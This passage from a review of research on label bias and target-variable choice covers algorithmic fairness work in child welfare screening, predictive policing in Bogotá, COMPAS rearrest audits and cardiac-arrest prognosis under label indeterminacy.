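Some methods keep the recorded labels but change how a model learns from them. Heinrich Jiang and Ofir Nachum proposed one in 2020 that repeatedly adjusts the weights of training cases until the model meets a chosen fairness standard. As Li and colleagues describe it, the weights depend only on a case's group and its recorded label. In the worked example, group A has 135 negative labels, of which 40 are wrong. Reweighting would give all 135 the same weight, so it might produce a fairer model but could not identify which labels to correct. But it does not depend on a model's confidence about individual cases, a dependence that makes DeCoLe vulnerable.

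In 2021, Jialu Wang and colleagues proposed correcting the training objective for label errors, but the user must already know each group's error rates, which are often unavailable. DeCoLe's estimates could in principle supply them. In 2009, Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders looked for the smallest change to the data that would make the groups' rates of positive labels equal or nearly equal. This introduces new errors wherever the true rates differ. DeCoLe has the advantage of not assuming equal rates.

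Li and colleagues see DeCoLe as complementary to methods that change the training, because an organisation can use a corrected dataset for many purposes besides training one model. That is a reasonable argument for cleaning the labels, but they did not compare DeCoLe with any of these methods. Neither paper reports an experiment in which a model was trained on the cleaned labels and its predictions were compared with the gold standard, so the results do not show how much fairer the resulting decisions would be.

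## Choosing what to predict in child welfare, policing and intensive care

Correcting errors in labels does little good if the labels record the wrong outcome. Much of De-Arteaga's other work concerns an earlier decision, the choice of target variable. For example, a child welfare agency might train a model to predict which children the authorities will remove from home. Even if the agency corrected every error in its records, a child who was harmed but stayed at home would not have a positive label.

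In *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2025) call selecting a target among the available proxies "an essential step", and warn that models trained on proxies "may fail to capture important dimensions of decision criteria". This is a moderate claim that leaves room for other steps, since a model with the right target can still be unfair for other reasons. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer (2025) go further in *Perils of Label Indeterminacy*, arguing that when nobody can know the outcome, predicting it is an "ill-posed" problem that better modelling cannot solve.

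### Learning from child welfare workers

American child welfare hotlines take reports of suspected abuse and neglect, and call workers decide which ones to investigate. De-Arteaga and her co-authors studied a hotline where a model already helped with this decision. Its label was out-of-home placement, meaning the authorities later removed the child from home. Agencies record placements carefully, and a placement usually follows serious danger. But a child can be harmed and not placed, because nobody finds out, a relative steps in or the family gets help. Placement also depends on the judgement of caseworkers and courts.

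The call workers' past decisions reflect some of what this label misses, since workers also weigh dangers that do not end in removal. But individual workers make mistakes, so the researchers wanted the model to learn from their decisions only in cases where workers would agree with each other. Usually only one worker assesses each call, so there is no second opinion to compare.

Their method estimates agreement indirectly. It first trains a model to predict the workers' decisions, then uses influence functions, which estimate how a prediction would change if particular training cases counted for more or less. Suppose the model predicts with high confidence that workers would investigate a certain call. The method infers that workers agree if the past decisions of many of them push the prediction in that direction. It does not infer agreement if the prediction depends mainly on one worker's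 decisions, or if different workers' decisions push it in opposite directions.

A second model then learns from a combined label. With D for the worker's decision and Y for the recorded outcome, the label is

D where the method infers agreement, and Y everywhere else.

The 2021 version of *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* reports that the call workers recognised some high-risk cases that the placement label did not fully capture, and that the combined label helped a model find more of them. The later article adds simulations in a clinical setting and concludes that combining outcomes with decisions predicts better than using either alone. The child welfare result is harder to interpret because no dataset records every child's true risk, and a model trained partly on workers' decisions can be expected to find more of the cases that worry workers.

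Workers may also agree because they share a bias. If nearly all of them are too quick to suspect poor families, their decisions will push the predictions for those families in the same direction, and the method will treat the prejudice as expertise. If workers wrongly investigate a family and the child stays safely at home, the original negative label is correct, but the method could replace it with the workers' mistaken decision. De-Arteaga and her colleagues acknowledge that their method fails when workers share a bias. In *Perils of Label Indeterminacy*, she and her co-authors call the assumption that agreement indicates correctness "unverifiable". The method is therefore safest where an organisation has independent reasons to trust its experts' shared judgement.

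### Crime reports in Bogotá

In policing, software companies have tried to solve a similar problem by choosing a better proxy. Hot spot systems predict where crime will occur so that police can patrol there. Kristian Lum and William Isaac showed in 2016 that a system trained on drug arrests would concentrate police in minority neighbourhoods. The extra patrols could then produce more arrests there, and the new arrest data could lead the system to send police back to the same places. PredPol, a leading vendor, replied that it did not use data on arrests or drug offences. Another vendor said its data came from victims' reports.

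Victims do not report every crime, and the share they report varies from place to place. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) tested whether this variation affects the systems' predictions. Police records do not show unreported crimes, so the team simulated them using a 2014 survey of about 10,000 people in Bogotá's 19 urban districts. Depending on the district, 5% to 18% of residents had been victims of crime in the previous half-year, and 13% to 33% of victims had told the police.

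The simulation generated six years of crimes to match each district's population and victimisation rate, then marked each crime as "reported" with a probability equal to the district's reporting rate. The team trained a model only on the reported crimes. For each of 189 days, it chose the 50 one-kilometre squares with the most predicted crime, about 5.7% of the city's area. The team repeated all this 50 times.

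The model was a self-exciting point process, which researchers first used for earthquakes and which resembles PredPol's published method. It predicts the rate of crime at place (x, y) and time t as

λ(x, y, t) = μ(x, y) + Σ g(t − t_k, x − x_k, y − y_k).

Here μ is a background rate and the sum runs over past crimes, each of which temporarily raises the expected rate nearby. The simulated crimes came from a process of the same form, so a poor choice of model cannot explain the errors. When trained on all crimes, the model selected about the right number of hot spots in every district.

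When the model used only reported crimes, its predicted hot spots shifted between districts. Usaquén had the city's highest victimisation rate and lowest reporting rate, and the model chose only 20.4% of the true number of hot spots there. In Kennedy it chose 126.1% of the true number, an average of 3.3 squares too many per day. The last column of the table gives the lowest true crime rate among the squares chosen in each district, averaged over days.

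| District | Victims of crime | Crimes reported | Lowest true rate chosen (crimes per square per day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rafael Uribe Uribe | 12% | 15% | 0.73 |
| Usaquén | 18% | 13% | 0.62 |
| Puente Aranda | 14% | 32% | 0.32 |
| Kennedy | 13% | 28% | 0.27 |

A square in Rafael Uribe Uribe therefore needed 2.7 times as much crime as one in Kennedy to get a patrol. The difference in reporting rates would account for a ratio of only about 1.9. Chance probably explains some of the rest, because the measure depends on whichever chosen square has the least crime each day.

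The districts that lost patrols included Usaquén, one of Bogotá's wealthiest, and Kennedy, which is mainly working and lower class. The label bias here is between places, and the survey had no information about victims' race or ethnicity.

Akpinar and colleagues tried an obvious correction, dividing each predicted rate by the district's reporting rate. This brought the number of hot spots per district closer to the truth, but the model often chose the wrong squares within a district. By chance, a larger share of crimes had gone unreported in some squares than in others, and a single multiplier cannot correct for that. The simulation may exaggerate this problem, because its population was scaled down to a fortieth of the real size to save computing time, and chance matters more when counts are small. However, real reporting rates also vary between neighbourhoods in the same district, a problem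 that the simulation leaves out and more data would not solve. Correcting for this variation would take separate surveys of hundreds of small areas. The surveys would also have to record where each crime happened, whereas they normally record only where the victim lives.

Later work has not removed the obstacle. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) applies one reporting rate to every Baltimore neighbourhood and lists this as a limitation. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) describes a way to find areas where reporting looks unusual compared with similar areas, but states that this does not estimate how much crime goes unreported.

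### Rearrest and reoffending

Courts use risk tools to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime, but developers train and test these tools on whether police arrest the defendant again. In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) cite surveys in which white Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, although Black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for drug offences. Limited evidence suggests that unequal enforcement matters much less for violent crime, so rearrest for a violent offence may be a better proxy than rearrest for any offence.

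Fogliato's team asked how much label bias would change the result of a fairness assessment. They assumed that police arrest no innocent people and catch every Black reoffender, but miss some white reoffenders. α is the share of all white defendants who reoffend but are not arrested. The team acknowledges that these assumptions are unrealistic, but α can also represent the extra share of white reoffenders whom police miss.

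They applied this to COMPAS, a commercial tool. In 2016 ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. Its defenders replied that the scores were calibrated across races as predictions of rearrest. If α were 4%, COMPAS could fail a standard test of calibration for reoffending, depending on which white defendants had escaped arrest. If α were about 7%, it might fail regardless of which ones had. In a different test, 20 missed reoffenders were enough to make COMPAS fail if all of them had scored 8 out of 10. That figure is a worst case, since the researchers searched for the most damaging arrangement.

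Label bias can also make a fair tool look unfair. The team built a tool from Pennsylvania sentencing data that seemed to overestimate white offenders' risk. The discrepancy could disappear if α were only 3%, or about 7% of white reoffenders, and the missed cases were spread across the scores in a particular way. If α were high enough, the tool could be underestimating their risk.

These figures show that an auditor who relies on rearrest needs outside evidence about enforcement before drawing conclusions about reoffending. They don't estimate how many reoffenders police miss. The need for outside evidence applies to both sides of the COMPAS dispute, because both measured errors against rearrest. If white and Black defendants actually reoffended at the same rate, most of the possible arrangements would make the racial gaps in error rates larger than ProPublica found.

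### Patients whose recovery nobody can know

Surveys can reveal some unreported crimes, but some outcomes in intensive care can never be known. Many patients resuscitated after a cardiac arrest are in a coma, and their doctors have to judge whether they could wake up. If the doctors see no chance, families usually agree to withdraw life support and the patient dies, so nobody can find out whether the patient would have recovered.

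Medical researchers commonly record deaths after the withdrawal of life support as failures to recover. De-Arteaga and Jonathan Elmer, an emergency physician at the University of Pittsburgh, warned in 2023 that this can create a self-fulfilling prophecy. Suppose doctors wrongly believe that a certain test result rules out recovery. They withdraw life support from patients with that result, all of those patients die, and a model trained on their records learns that the result predicts death. Its predictions then lead doctors to withdraw life support from more patients, and every prediction appears correct when checked against the records.

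*Perils of Label Indeterminacy* examines the alternatives. Label indeterminacy means that some true labels are unknowable and that every way of filling them in depends on arbitrary choices or unverifiable assumptions. The study covered 2,676 patients at one American hospital. Doctors had withdrawn life support from 1,650 (61.7%) of them. An international panel of 38 experts reviewed many of these cases and estimated each patient's chance of recovery if treatment had continued. The researchers used the 1,428 cases that received three ratings.

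They trained models with ten ways of handling the unknown labels, and the table below shows six. The middle column gives each model's AUC for patients with known outcomes, which is the chance that the model ranks a random patient who recovered above a random one who did not. The last column gives the share of withdrawn patients whose predicted chance of recovery was at most 1%, a threshold doctors often use when considering withdrawal.

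| Treatment of the unknown labels | AUC, known outcomes | Withdrawn patients given at most a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Assume that every withdrawal was right | 0.925 | 52.0% |
| Use the panel only where all three experts saw at most a 1% chance, and reweight the known cases | 0.921 | 42.7% |
| Leave these patients out | 0.925 | 30.1% |
| Copy the outcome of the most similar patient with a known one | 0.924 | 23.4% |
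| Use all three experts' ratings | 0.927 | 6.7% |
| Use the most optimistic rating | 0.926 | 0.6% |

The ten models perform almost equally well on patients whose outcomes can be checked, but their predictions differ widely for withdrawn patients, whose outcomes can't be. For 323 withdrawn patients (19.6%), at least one model predicted a chance of at most 1% while another predicted more than 10%. The models also ranked patients differently, so raising or lowering all of one model's predictions would not make them match the others. For one patient, the model that used the most optimistic ratings predicted a chance of over 70%, while the model that copied similar patients predicted less than 5%. For another patient, the two models' predictions were reversed.

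The researchers' method explains some of this spread. They converted each rating to the top of its range, so a "small chance" of 5% to 10% counted as 10%, which makes the models based on the panel more optimistic. The 19.6% also counts the most extreme pair among ten models, including some whose assumptions Schoeffer and colleagues say are false for these data. The model built by assuming that every withdrawal was right and the one built by copying similar patients conflicted in this way for 203 patients. The models that used all the ratings, their average or the most optimistic one never conflicted with each other by this standard. How the ratings were combined therefore mattered less than whether they were used, although they are still opinions about something that never happened.

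AUC measures only ranking, so it may also hide differences that known outcomes can reveal. In *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, Shen, Huang, Elmer and colleagues (2026) studied 2,497 patients. They found that models with similar AUCs differed substantially in their Brier scores, which measure how close predicted probabilities come to what happened. Bringing their own model closer to experts' guesses about unknown outcomes generally made it less accurate on known ones. They treat the balance between the two as a choice that developers should make openly. More testing can rule out some models, but it cannot show which model is right about the patients who died after withdrawal of life support.

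Schoeffer and colleagues suggest that a system could instead predict how experts have assessed similar patients, or whether experts tend to agree, and leave the doctor to judge the chance of recovery. These labels can be known, but the experts may share the same undue pessimism, and a busy doctor may read "experts saw no chance" as "there is no chance". The researchers therefore want designers to tell users exactly what a system predicts and how that differs from what they need to know.

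### How much depends on the target

*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, by Marina Ceccon and colleagues, supports De-Arteaga's emphasis on labels, but also shows that the damage depends on what else goes into the model. The researchers compared three problems: too little data on a group, biased labels, and features that reveal which group a person belongs to. (They call these features "proxies", but don't mean stand-ins for an outcome.) They concluded that too little data causes less discrimination than people usually assume, and that biased labels combined with revealing features can be far worse. The researchers added errors to existing labels, so they did not test what happens when developers choose a different target.

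Michael Zanger-Tishler, Julian Nyarko and Sharad Goel deal more directly with a flawed target in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*. When the label is a proxy, adding a feature can make predictions of the true outcome worse, even though developers often include every available feature because they expect more information to improve predictions. Their rule is to leave out a feature if, after controlling for the model's other features, it is correlated with the proxy in one direction and with the true outcome in the other.

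Their main example is using a person's neighbourhood to predict crime from arrest records. The invented figures below show how the signs can differ. In these figures, the same people offend every year, and police never arrest anyone else.

| | Heavily policed area | Lightly policed area |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Offenders | 500 | 500 |
| Offenders arrested each year | 60% | 20% |
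| People not arrested last year | 700 | 900 |
| Offenders among them | 200 (29%) | 400 (44%) |
| Expected arrests among them this year | 120 (17%) | 80 (9%) |

Among people with no arrest last year, those in the heavily policed area are less likely to be offenders but more likely to be arrested. A model that uses only last year's arrests gives all 1,600 of these people the same score. If it also uses the neighbourhood, it predicts arrests better but wrongly ranks those in the heavily policed area as more likely to be offenders. The chance that it ranks a random offender above a random non-offender falls from 70% to 65%.

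A developer who has to use arrest as the target can therefore still reduce the harm by choosing features carefully. Applying the rule requires knowing only the direction of each feature's relationship with actual crime. The records lack this information, but a modest survey might provide it.

Other researchers would rather improve the measurement itself. Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach argued in 2021 for measurement models, which specify how observable quantities relate to an unobservable construct. Developers can then combine several imperfect indicators and test whether the result behaves as the construct should. The hate speech score that Li and colleagues used as a gold standard came from such a model. A better proxy can also be enough. The makers of the health-cost algorithm removed most of the measured bias by adding chronic conditions to its target.

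Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky accept the value of good proxies but reply that they are often missing or too expensive. The work on expert consistency starts from a related problem, that often no single proxy is good enough. The cardiac arrest panel gives an idea of how much time expert ratings take. At about four patients per one-hour session, with at least three experts in each, rating 1,428 patients would take more than 1,000 hours of leading specialists' time, and the ratings would still be informed guesses.
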